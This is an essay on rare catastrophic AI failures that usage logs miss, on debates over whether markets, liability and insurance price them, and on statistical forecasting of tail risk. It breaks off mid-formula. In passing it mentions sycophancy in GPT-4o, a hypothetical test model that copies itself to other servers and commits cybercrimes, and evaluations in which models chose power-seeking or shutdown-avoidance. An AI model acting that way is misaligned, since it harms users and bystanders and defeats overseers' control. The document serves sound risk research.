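# Rare catastrophic AI failures that never appear in usage data, and whether reputation and liability can price them

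## How a dangerous failure can stay out of usage data

AI companies learn about many of their products' faults only after release, from users. Users rate bad answers poorly, complain, or leave, and the company fixes the product because bad products cost it money. In this loose sense, faults have a market price, and developers have a reason to spend up to that price to remove them.

Pricing risk through reputation and liability relies on observed faults. Some AI failures may be so rare, or may depend on such unusual circumstances, that usage data shows no sign of them before the first one happens, and the first one could be a disaster. For example, a model could talk someone through the release of a poison, or an automated agent could bring down a payment system. The risk of an event with a very low probability and a very large loss is usually called tail risk.

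Reputation and liability might still make developers pay to prevent such a disaster. After an accident, customers and investors may desert a company, and it may have a legal duty to compensate the people harmed. But these losses come after the accident, so they encourage precautions only if the company looks ahead. People disagree about how far ahead a company will look when its own records show nothing wrong, as can happen even when the danger is real.

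### What developers learn from use

Usage data is what a developer learns from its customers' use of a product: ratings, comparison tests, automatic logs and complaints.

A rating is one user's opinion of one answer, usually a click on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, treats negative ratings as more informative than positive ones. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI has also turned ratings into a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to raise.

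An A/B test gives a new version of the model to a small number of users and compares their behaviour with that of users on the old one. OpenAI looks at total thumbs up and down, which of two side-by-side answers people prefer, and how much they use each version. Because the test records averages, a new version that pleases most people slightly more will win even if it harms one person in ten million.

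Telemetry, the automatic logging of use, covers a great deal of activity but in little depth. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) draws on exact counts of consumers' daily messages and on each account's country, subscription plan and rough age bracket, but it uses only a sample of what the messages said. The sample took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations over some thirteen months, and language models sorted these messages into categories without any person reading them. Daily traffic rose from 451 million messages in June 2024 to 2,627 million in June 2025, so if growth was steady, the sample held roughly one message in every half million. The study also left out deleted conversations, users who had opted out of sharing their messages for training, users who gave their age as under 18, people who used ChatGPT without logging in, business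 customers, and accounts that OpenAI had banned. These exclusions were reasonable for OpenAI's study of ordinary use, but a search for dangerous failures would probably begin with the banned accounts.

Complaints take the most effort from users, who have to notice a harm, connect it with the product and report it.

Together, these sources work well for detecting frequent faults. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which then ran ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, had generally looked good, but none of those used before launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway because users in the A/B test seemed to like it. After the release,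 users complained that the model had become obsequious, as the newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts. After two days of watching early use and feedback, OpenAI concluded that they were right. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

OpenAI thinks a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped cause the fault, but the fault lasted less than a week.

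Analysts can also find a frequent fault in logs without waiting for complaints. In a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic describes running an automatic classifier over conversations in which people asked its Claude models for personal guidance. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, and in 38% of those about spirituality. At the 9% rate, the chance that a random sample of a hundred guidance conversations would contain no sycophancy is less than one in ten thousand.

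### Low stakes and high stakes

The sycophantic update did harm a little at a time, and OpenAI could withdraw it before the harm added up to very much. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), defined this kind of situation in *Low stakes alignment*. A setting is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions, and care only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than the developer needs to collect new data and retrain the model. The developer can then train the model on whatever cases come up, without having to foresee the difficult ones. When the world changes, the model performs badly for a while and then adapts, which does little harm overall because each decision in that period does little harm.

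Christiano also states the idea mathematically. Let ρ be the largest possible gap in value between the best and worst things the system could do in any one decision. Let k be the number of decisions that pass before the developer can train the model on what has happened. The goal in a low-stakes setting is that, after T decisions, the system's total shortfall relative to a well-behaved one grows no faster than ρk√T. A hundred times as many decisions raises this limit only tenfold, so the shortfall per decision shrinks towards zero as use continues.

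Christiano acknowledges two weaknesses in the argument. Proofs of this kind hold for simple, bowl-shaped training problems. Neural network training is not bowl-shaped, though he expects a similar result there on heuristic grounds. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the developer can train on a perfect measure of good behaviour, which thumbs-up and thumbs-down data clearly was not in April 2025.

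The bound is useful only when ρk, the total damage that the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. If one decision can cause a $100 billion accident, then ρ is at least $100 billion, and the developer could meet the goal exactly and still have the accident. Christiano splits the alignment problem roughly into the low-stakes part and "handling catastrophes", and says that he does not quite know how to formulate the latter. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls risks high-stakes when a single failure can be catastrophic. Feedback that arrives after such a failure comes too late to correct it.

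Frequent harms that are slow to appear, or too slight for any one user to notice, are a different problem from rare failures. The logs contain many instances of them, but they are hard to recognise. OpenAI ran into this difficulty with GPT‑4o, and admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes catastrophic risks as large (losses above about $100 million), infrequent and acute, meaning sudden. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has an interest in the subject, though the definition does not depend on it. Rarity matters as much as size, because frequent disasters would be obvious to the market. If AI disasters were frequent and engineers could not quickly stop them, Trout expects that industry activity would collapse and investment would slow greatly.

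A dangerous failure can be absent from usage data because it is too rare per use, because it needs conditions that have not yet arisen, or because it happens where there is no customer to report it. More than one of these reasons can apply at once.

### Too rare to have happened yet

Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries before release, but afterward it may answer billions a day. Jones and colleagues point out that because the test is so much smaller, it can miss a failure even when its questions perfectly match what users will ask.

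Failures can be rare partly because a language model picks its words with some randomness, so the same question can draw a harmless answer a thousand times and a harmful one the next time. An input's elicitation probability is the chance that it draws a specified bad output when the model answers once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 plainly harmful requests, such as one for help writing an email that tricks people out of their banking details, to five models that their makers had trained to refuse. When each model gave only its most predictable answer, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These are small models, an automatic judge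 decided what counted as harmful, and a scam email is not a catastrophe. However, the experiment does show that a model that looks safe on one try can still have a low but real chance of answering many requests harmfully.

Angell and colleagues give a simple sum for what this means at scale. If a model answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, it will produce one harmful output a day on average. (On any particular day the chance of at least one is about 63%. Their footnote runs the two figures together, and the difference becomes important when the average is close to one.)

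The same calculation works for much rarer failures. Chatterji and colleagues counted 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in July 2025, or about 2.5 billion a day. Suppose that a chatbot gives that many responses a day and that one response in a trillion leads to a catastrophe. This rate is invented, but it would result if one input in a million were of a dangerous type and the elicitation probability for that type were one in a million. Over a year the chatbot gives about 912 billion responses, so the expected number of catastrophes is about 0.9. If each response is an independent draw, the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.9), or about 40%. If the developer replaces its model every 90 days, each model gives only 225 billion responses and has about an 80% chance of being replaced without having caused a catastrophe.

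If each catastrophe costs $100 billion, the expected loss is about $91 billion a year, or ten cents per response. Yet the logs will most probably contain no catastrophes over the model's whole life.

| Failure rate per response | Expected failures a year | Chance of none in 90 days | Chance of none in a year | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100 billion | 9.1 | 11% | 0.01% | about $910 billion |
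| One in a trillion | 0.91 | 80% | 40% | about $91 billion |
| One in 10 trillion | 0.09 | 98% | 91% | about $9 billion |

The developer would almost certainly learn of the failure within the year if its rate were one in 100 billion, but almost certainly not if the rate were one in 10 trillion, even though the expected loss would still be about $9 billion.

A clean record is weak evidence of safety. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that the failure rate is one in a trillion and that the failure can never happen. After 90 days with no failure, she should lower her probability of the one-in-a-trillion rate from 50% to about 44%. If the developer then releases a new model, which may have a different rate, she should move part of the way back towards 50%.

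The $91 billion is an average over years in which the actual bill would be nothing, $100 billion, or more. It also assumes that the chatbot stays in service after the first catastrophe. If the developer switched it off at once, there could be at most one catastrophe a year, with a probability of about 60%, and the expected loss would fall to about $60 billion. Higher traffic would raise the expected loss. OpenAI has since claimed more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), compared with 700 million in July 2025. If they send messages at the 2025 rate, traffic is nearer 3.7 billion messages a day, and the chance of a year without a catastrophe falls to about 26%. Statisticians have methods for trying to estimate the failure rate before the first failure happens.

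### Conditions that have not arisen yet

The calculation above assumes that every response has the same chance of failing, but many failures will happen only under particular conditions. For example, an agent that manages electricity supply might cope well with any single breakdown but do exactly the wrong thing when two neighbouring grids fail together. The rate of this failure is zero until both grids fail, even over billions of decisions, and then the failure is close to certain. More usage data from before that point provides no information about the failure.

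Jones and colleagues use the term distribution shift for the general problem that a model's inputs in service differ from those in its tests. They note that a developer can close part of the gap with data from a beta test, in which real users try the model early, but that this does not help with changes over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, which draws on a sample of 0.1% of users with recent accounts, reports that six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day and have doubled the number of distinct tasks they have tried. Earlier logs may not include these new tasks.

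Changes in the models can also keep a dangerous failure out of usage data, because a model that works longer without supervision gets into situations that shorter tasks do not reach. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company found new kinds of failure during limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks. OpenAI's tests had not captured these failures, and the company paused access to the model.

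A trigger may also reach thousands of copies of one model on the same day, and they could all make the same mistake. The lottery sum treats failures as independent and spreads them evenly through the year, so it would then be badly wrong about the first failure.

### Harm where there is no customer

Ratings, comparison tests, telemetry and complaints all come from customers. A bystander has no account and cannot rate the response, and the customer will not always report the harm on the bystander's behalf. For example, Jones and colleagues use requests for instructions on making chlorine gas as a test case. A person who wanted those instructions and got them would appear in the data as a satisfied user.

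The economics of accidents distinguishes product accidents, which harm a firm's own customers, from third-party accidents (Trout's "non-product accidents"), which harm people who never dealt with the firm. Trout classifies accidents by this distinction and by the size and frequency of the harm, and gives an AI example for each combination.

| | Product accident | Third-party accident |
|---|---|---|
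| Small and frequent | A consumer follows faulty advice from a model and comes to minor harm | A model reproduces someone else's copyrighted material |
| Catastrophic | A firm uses another firm's coding agent, which introduces a bug into a core technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns and delays | A model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down |

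The chlorine-gas customer fits this scheme awkwardly. Trout covers accidents and excludes deliberate attacks and misuse, because the people who commit them cannot insure against them. The customer would carry out the poisoning deliberately, but from the developer's side it would look much more like an accident, an unintended result of its product that harms outsiders.

In Trout's example of a model that escapes during testing, there are no customers yet because the company has not released the product. Harm to outsiders at this stage is no longer purely hypothetical. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed incidents in which models reached real organisations during evaluations. A developer may well find such an event in its own test logs, but its customers, investors and insurers cannot see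 those logs. They will hear of the event only if the company discloses it or the victim traces it back to the company.

The coding-agent case harms both a customer and people who aren't customers. The firm that bought the agent will complain loudly. The people whose services stopped may never have heard of the agent's maker, and they could suffer much larger losses. Any complaints begin only after the platform is down.

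## Three views on whether incentives reach such failures

Fear of lawsuits and of losing customers and investors could still lead the developer of a coding agent to prevent a shutdown that would mostly hurt strangers. Whether that fear is strong enough depends on how much the developer would lose in an accident and how likely it thinks one is. Suppose a precaution would cut the yearly probability of a $100 billion accident from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. It would save $10 million a year on average, so society should be willing to spend up to that much on it. If the accident would cost the developer $20 billion, the precaution is worth only $2 million a year to the developer. If the developer believes the accident can't happen, the precaution is worth nothing to it.

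A developer can therefore spend too little because its own loss would be smaller than the total harm, or because it underestimates the probability. People who expect markets and courts to provide most of the incentive think that neither gap is very large. Others think that both are large, at least for the worst accidents, and a third group believes that new rules on liability and insurance could close much of both gaps. Some people belong to more than one camp. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, distrusts lawsuits as a way to make companies careful, but he has also argued bluntly that the market will not do it either.

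### Markets and courts will do most of the work

If a product has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing its buyer $10,000 in damage, a buyer who knows this will pay about $10 less for it. A manufacturer that can remove the fault for $6 a unit can then raise its price by $10 and keep the difference, so it has a reason to fix the fault even without the threat of a lawsuit.

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who study the economics of law, doubt that product liability is worth its cost for widely sold products. They argue that market forces and safety regulation already push the makers of these products towards safety, and that many injured people have insurance that covers their losses. Lawsuits, in their view, therefore add little safety or compensation, and they are expensive.

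Business customers may push AI developers further than ordinary consumers would. An accounting program that lost one invoice in a thousand would be almost impossible to sell, so its maker has to remove faults that any single user would rarely encounter. Holden Karnofsky, who disagrees with this argument, summarises it on his blog Cold Takes as the view that a company needs safe systems to have a viable product, so "the market takes care of it". Anthropic similarly told investors in its 2026 share prospectus that the market will reward safety.

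The owners of a valuable company also have a reason to avoid disaster regardless of what customers ask for. Most of a leading AI company's value lies in expected future profits, which vanish if the company closes. Trout, drawing on the economists Evans and Gilpatric, calls this the survival motive. It can be much stronger than the fear of damages. If an accident leads to a $2 billion court award but also destroys a company worth $500 billion, the owners lose 250 times the award. Such owners might even take more care than the harm justifies.

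A disaster at one developer would probably hurt its rivals too. Customers may not distinguish one company's models from another's, and legislators might restrict them all. This gives each company a reason to want the others to be careful and to agree on common standards. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), law professor Gabriel Weil notes that AI companies are already buying insurance for their agents and joining efforts to build safety standards linked to insurance, but he does not think voluntary action will be enough.

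None of this helps bystanders much, because they aren't customers and can't be compensated through a lower price. But they can sue, even without a contract. Under negligence law, a company that fails to take reasonable care and injures someone has to pay for the harm. In the comments on Hyperdimensional, Ball's newsletter, a reader named Cullen defends applying this rule to AI developers. Cullen argues that someone has to bear the loss, and that the developer could have invested in safety much more easily than the victim. Cullen adds that companies can already cite compliance with industry standards as evidence of reasonable care, and that a jury is free to disagree.

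In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, Kristian Stout (2026) would add only a few rules. He thinks the danger usually lies in particular capabilities and who can get access to them, so policymakers should target those rather than whole systems. He wants them to write clear rules against specific kinds of misuse, enforce them, and let companies work freely within them. He thinks identity checks, like those banks carry out, are at least worth considering for customers who want the most sensitive capabilities.

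Stout expects most of the protection to come from defensive AI. The same abilities that make an attack possible can help detect and respond to it, and he wants firms, local bodies and eventually individuals to have them. Heavy oversight by a few licensed organisations could slow that spread when it matters most. His argument is about misuse, though. If an agent running an electricity grid did the wrong thing without being attacked, the victims would have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

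### Markets and courts will miss the largest risks

The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues the opposite in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, written while the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal. He thinks that AI will produce black swans and that developers have too little reason to prevent them. Nassim Taleb popularised the term for extreme events that people fail to predict and then find easy to explain.

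Kolt blames competition for part of this. After OpenAI's GPT-3 and ChatGPT, Google, DeepMind and Meta scrambled to catch up. In such a race, money spent on safety can't go to research, and companies may not use a working safety measure if it makes the product perform worse. Reputation can also discourage caution, since a company that holds back its most impressive system may seem to have fallen behind. He fears that careful companies will lose ground until the least careful ones lead the industry.

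Competition would matter less if developers paid for the damage. Kolt uses AI coding tools to illustrate why they don't. Researchers have found that these tools are more likely to add new bugs when the code they are given already has bugs. The programmer ends up with worse software, but the people who use it suffer most, although they never touched the tool. Kolt compares their losses to the harm from carbon emissions, which the emitter does not pay for.

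He gives several reasons why lawsuits will not fix this. The tool causes the loss only indirectly, and the programmer who failed to check the code may be liable instead. Each victim may lose too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile, even when their combined losses are large. And the total may be more than any one company or insurer can pay.

Kolt also doubts that customers can give developers the incentive. The buyer who pays $10 less for a dangerous product has to know that it is dangerous, but programmers may be unable to judge how secure the generated code is, in which case they will not pay extra for a safer tool. Developers may also not know how to build a safer tool, and programmers who realise this may stop asking for one.

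In a passage quoted in Ryan Baker's *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (2026), Ball imagines someone using an Anthropic model to carry out a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. He puts Anthropic's worth at $800 billion, so a lawsuit for the full amount would bankrupt it several times over. Once an accident is big enough to bankrupt the company, a bigger one costs it nothing extra. Ball concludes that companies have "little incentive to avoid" catastrophes if doing so costs real money today.

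Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it owes more than it can pay, so the excess does not deter it. According to an analysis in Lawfare, victims bear the shortfall, and competition between developers worsens the problem because any firm that moves computing power and money from capabilities to safety risks falling behind rivals that do not.

Ball still supports some government action. In May 2026, according to AI Law Wiki (2026), he and Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, called in the *New York Times* for mandatory safety audits of the most advanced models. He has since announced, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, that he is joining OpenAI to build a team on frontier AI policy. Ramakrishnan (2026) also wants checks before an accident. Society depends heavily on AI developers to discover and understand the risks of their own models, and Ramakrishnan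 considers after-the-fact liability on its own "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". Government bodies or neutral experts could instead make sure that developers investigate properly.

A developer might also be willing to spend enough on safety and still miss the worst failures, because it looks for them in the wrong way. The usual way to improve a product is to fix problems as they appear, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic update. That may do very little if most of the risk lies in the rarest failures. Suppose that a system's failures cost between $1 million and $100 billion each, and that failures a hundred times as costly happen a tenth as often. (The probability density of a loss of size x is proportional to x^(−1.5).) A developer that eliminated every failure costing less than $1 billion would prevent about 97% of all failures but only about 10% of the expected loss.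 Without the $100 billion ceiling, the expected loss would be infinite even after the developer eliminated the smaller failures.

The developer in this example would have a much cleaner record, and its customers and investors would have fewer reasons to worry, but 90% of the expected loss would remain.

Rare failures may also have little in common, in which case repairing one would not help prevent the others. Suppose a system has 100 parts and some failures happen only when a particular six of them interact. There are about 1.2 billion ways to choose six parts from 100, so if one combination in a million is dangerous, the system contains about 1,200 dangerous combinations. Unless some of them shared a cause, a developer that found and repaired one a week would need about 23 years to fix them all, and it would replace the system long before then.

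These figures are invented, and the real pattern of losses from AI is unknown. Software companies have also built very valuable products by releasing buggy programs and fixing them later. That works when no single bug can do much harm, which is the low-stakes condition Christiano describes.

### The incentive falls short, but the law can repair it

Weil agrees with the pessimists that customer demand fails, but he thinks it fails for a reason legislators can address. He compares AI with the electrical goods that Underwriters Laboratories (UL) tests. UL began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who needed honest assessments of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned down. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, which could tempt UL to be lenient. Weil thinks the arrangement still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might hurt, so they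 want a mark they can trust.

Much of the risk from advanced AI falls on outsiders. The proposals in this group aim to make someone with money at stake care about those outsiders before an accident happens.

Stricter liability would make developers bear more of the cost. Weil also wants courts to award punitive damages after a near miss, an event that did little or no harm but could have become a disaster, so that the company pays for the risk it took. Compulsory insurance, which both Weil and Trout favour, would give insurers a financial reason to examine developers and demand changes. Catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a defined disaster happens, could cover risks that insurance can't. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes them for this purpose and also to force AI laboratories to adopt tougher safety standards.

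Weil does not claim that insurance would solve the whole problem. Insurers can go bankrupt too, and in an extreme catastrophe an insurer would have no more at stake than an auditor paid by the developer. The chance of such an event would hardly affect the premium. He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight for the risks that premiums don't reflect.

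### How they answer one another

Baker agrees with Ball about the structure of the problem but thinks he is wrong to call the incentive small. A company that stands to lose everything has a strong reason to avoid disaster, but that reason doesn't grow with damage beyond the point of bankruptcy. On Baker's assumptions, avoiding a 1-in-10,000 chance of Ball's cyberattack would be worth $500 million to society and $40 million to the company. He accepts that AI companies have done outstanding work on safety, but objects that nobody has a commercial reason to spend the remaining $460 million.

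This also matters for the survival motive. The owners in the earlier example lost $500 billion over an accident with a $2 billion award, so they had more than enough reason to be careful. If the same owners faced a $5 trillion accident, they would still lose $500 billion, a tenth of the harm. The optimists could therefore be right about accidents of a few billion dollars and wrong about the largest ones.

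Ball and his readers argued about lawsuits in the same comments on Hyperdimensional. He complained that the debate about liability fixates on extreme risks that nobody really understands, while businesses and insurers want to know what they face now. He thinks contracts can deal with many ordinary harms, including some to outsiders, and fears that lawyers would stretch any law about catastrophes to cover everyday activities. He also said a wide empirical literature casts serious doubt on whether the threat of lawsuits makes companies take precautions at all.

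Cullen replied that markets are always less efficient than theory predicts, but that price signals such as liability are still among the better tools available. He admitted some scepticism about how well negligence law would manage tail risks. Another commenter pointed out that a contract cannot settle what a developer owes a victim who never signed one. Ball had already conceded that contracts do not address catastrophes.

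The sharpest recent dispute is about who should check AI developers. Ball favours what he calls private governance. Under such proposals, the government chooses the safety outcomes and licenses private organisations to verify that developers achieve them. Stout objects that the verifiers would need access to companies' systems and the power to withdraw certificates, so the scheme would depend on strong state enforcement. The verifiers would also collect fees from the companies they assess, as the credit-rating agencies did.

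Weil makes the same comparison. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers could shop for the agency that would rate their securities most favorably, and he expects AI developers to do the same with verifiers. SB 813, a California bill that failed this year, would also have protected certified developers from some lawsuits, which Weil thinks would encourage them to do only what earned the certificate. Stout concludes that rules should be narrower and intermediaries fewer, whereas Weil wants to replace the verifier with an insurer that loses money when it is wrong.

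Weil also hopes that ordinary precautions will prevent catastrophes. He argues that better security against theft, stronger containment during tests and closer monitoring of agents reduce both insurable harms and uninsurable catastrophes. If he is right, a developer does not have to find the 1,200 dangerous combinations one by one, because a system that cannot leave its test environment does less damage whichever combination causes the failure. But an agent that already controls the electricity supply would need a different precaution.

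Karnofsky replies to the optimists that training does make models behave better as far as anyone can tell, but that a developer cannot train away a fault it has no way of noticing.

### Six questions that divide them

1. Can anyone know the probability of a disaster before the first one? Owners who want their company to survive will still spend too little if they believe that the probability is zero. An insurer also needs some estimate, although Weil says that it can charge a cautious price when the evidence is thin.

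2. Do small failures warn of large ones? If they do, developers can learn from cheap mistakes, and damages for near misses would fall on the right companies. If rare failures have little in common with frequent ones, a developer could repair everything it sees and remain almost as dangerous.

3. Do markets punish a disaster in proportion to the harm? The optimistic view needs customers and investors to react strongly, including when the victims are strangers to them.

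4. Do financial markets price rare losses in advance? A fall in the share price after an accident comes too late for the victims. Investors can encourage precautions only if they mark down a reckless company while its record is still clean.

5. Does liability reach losses larger than the firm? Ball's $5 trillion example suggests that it does not, and much of the case for repairing the incentive rests on finding ways to extend it.

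6. Will insurers and investors carry the risk? Compulsory insurance and catastrophe bonds need people who are willing to put up enough money, and who will charge careless developers more than careful ones.

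## Whether the probability can be known before the first disaster

A developer or insurer trying to price a disaster that has not happened can at least use the clean record to put an upper limit on its probability.

Suppose each response has the same small chance p of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that n responses cause none is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So if n responses have caused no catastrophe, the developer can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n, because with a higher p this would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

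The chatbot in the earlier example gives 2.5 billion responses a day and causes a catastrophe once in a trillion responses. Ruling out that rate would take 3 trillion responses without a catastrophe, or 1,200 days of use. The developer replaced the model after 90 days, when it could rule out only rates above about one in 75 billion. A chatbot that failed at that rate would cause about 12 catastrophes a year. If each one cost $100 billion, the developer's clean record would be consistent with any expected loss from zero to about $1.2 trillion a year.

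Ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as long, so ruling out a rate of one in 10 trillion would take about 33 years. The count also largely starts over with each new model.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers ran into this limit when computers began to control aircraft. Aviation regulators expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked what someone with no initial opinion about the failure rate should conclude from a failure-free record. If every possible rate λ has equal weight at the start, then after t hours without a failure the weight on each rate is proportional to e^(−λt). Averaging over those weights gives a chance of t/(t + s) that the system will survive another s hours,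 which is one half when s equals t. Engineers would therefore need to observe a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, to have an even chance of a billion more.

A chatbot with 90 clean days behind it has, on the same reasoning, an even chance of 90 more and about a one-in-five chance of getting through the next year without a failure. These estimates are pessimistic because the starting assumption treats very high failure rates as just as likely as very low ones. Someone with good reason to think the system is safe could be more confident, but most of that confidence would come from that reason and very little from the record.

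In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered ways around the problem. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take more than a decade to build up a billion hours. They also considered having separate teams write the same program so that the versions could check one another. If each of two versions fails in one hour out of 100,000, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and finding out whether the versions fail independently enough would take as much testing as the engineers had hoped to avoid. A developer that uses one AI model to check another has the same difficulty, particularly if both models learned from similar data.

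*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to do that.

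Waymo's taxis had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. Over that distance, average human drivers would have been in crashes that killed about 1.4 people, so a fleet no safer than they are would have a 25% chance of no deaths. Crashes with serious injuries are much more common, and Waymo reports about 90% fewer of them than human drivers would have on the same roads. The mileage is therefore good evidence about serious injuries but weak evidence about deaths, unless one assumes that deaths fall along with them.

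### Extrapolating from the most dangerous inputs

If a failure is much rarer than one in n, a sample of n trials will almost always contain none. Testers who only count failures then cannot tell a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20, as Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Testers can learn more if they measure how close each trial came to failing.

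Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of rare failures using elicitation probabilities. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, so researchers can work out the chance that a query would produce a particular harmful sentence without waiting for the sentence to appear. Two queries that both draw a refusal may have elicitation probabilities as different as one in a hundred and one in a billion.

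The method forecasts how the highest elicitation probabilities will rise as the number of queries grows. Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Testers who run 1,000 queries see a highest value of roughly Q(1,000), and they want to predict something like Q(100,000).

Most elicitation probabilities are tiny, so the researchers first turn each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads the tiny values out. They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution, for which the fraction S(ψ) of queries scoring above ψ obeys a simple rule when ψ is high:

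log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a and intercept b come from a straight line fitted to the ten highest scores in the test. One query in n scores above the threshold for n, so log(1/n) = aψ + b, and the threshold is ψ = −(log n + b)/a. (The paper prints b with the opposite sign.) Since a probability p has the score ψ = −log(−log p), the probability at the threshold is Q(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

In practice, each tenfold increase in n shrinks the exponent of Q(n), the failure probability of the worst query among n, by the same fraction. Suppose Q(100) is 10^−6 and Q(1,000) is 10^−4, so the exponent shrinks by a third. If that pattern continues, Q(10,000) is about 10^−2.7, or one in 460, and Q(100,000) about 10^−1.8, or one in 60. A developer that drew one answer to each of 1,000 test queries would almost certainly see no failure, but 100,000 queries would probably include one that fails at least once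 in every 60 attempts.

To check the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They measured elicitation probabilities in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each. They then divided the queries into small sets to represent tests and large sets to represent use after release. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the set sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close.

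Jones and colleagues compared these forecasts with a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores (a log-normal model) and estimates the extremes from its tail. The errors below are typical factors, calculated from the average errors they report on a logarithmic scale.

| Forecast | Extreme value method | Log-normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability: typical error | Factor of about 50 | Factor of about 230 |
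| Highest elicitation probability: forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Share of queries above a danger threshold: typical error | Factor of about 6 | Factor of about 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output: typical error | Factor of about 20 | Factor of about 330 |

The log-normal model did badly because ordinary queries determine the shape of its curve. When the test grew from 100 queries to 1,000, the model's typical error on the share of dangerous queries rose from a factor of about 2,000 to about 11,000. A developer who understands average use very well could misjudge that share in the same way.

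The extreme value method also made some very poor forecasts. Although 72% were within a factor of ten, the average error was a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high because it gives developers false reassurance.

Even so, a forecast within a factor of ten could be very useful for pricing. If a developer that had thought a disaster impossible learns that its expected loss is between $9 billion and $900 billion a year, it has a reason to spend billions.

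Most of these experiments measured the chance of one exact sentence, although a model could give the same dangerous information in many other words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues drew hundreds of answers to each query and looked for a telltale word. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half. To test for bad behaviour without a malicious user, they also wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked multiple-choice questions that offered the model a chance to gain power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Their predictions of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the log-normal model. But a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does on a real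 task.

### Sampling from a more dangerous model

The researchers relied on exact sentences because drawing thousands of answers to every query takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues reduce that computation with importance sampling, an old statistical technique for rare events.

If a model gives a harmful answer to some request once in 10,000 tries, 500 tries have a 95% chance of producing no harmful answers. Importance sampling draws the answers from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers much more often, and corrects for the alteration. If the altered copy is 5,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. If half of 500 answers are harmful and each has this weight, the estimated failure rate is 250 × (1/5,000) ÷ 500, or one in 10,000.

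In general, for a request c, the researchers draw k answers x₁, …, x_k from the altered model q. An automatic judge h gives each answer a 1 if it is harmful and a 0 if it is not. With p as the original model, the estimate is:

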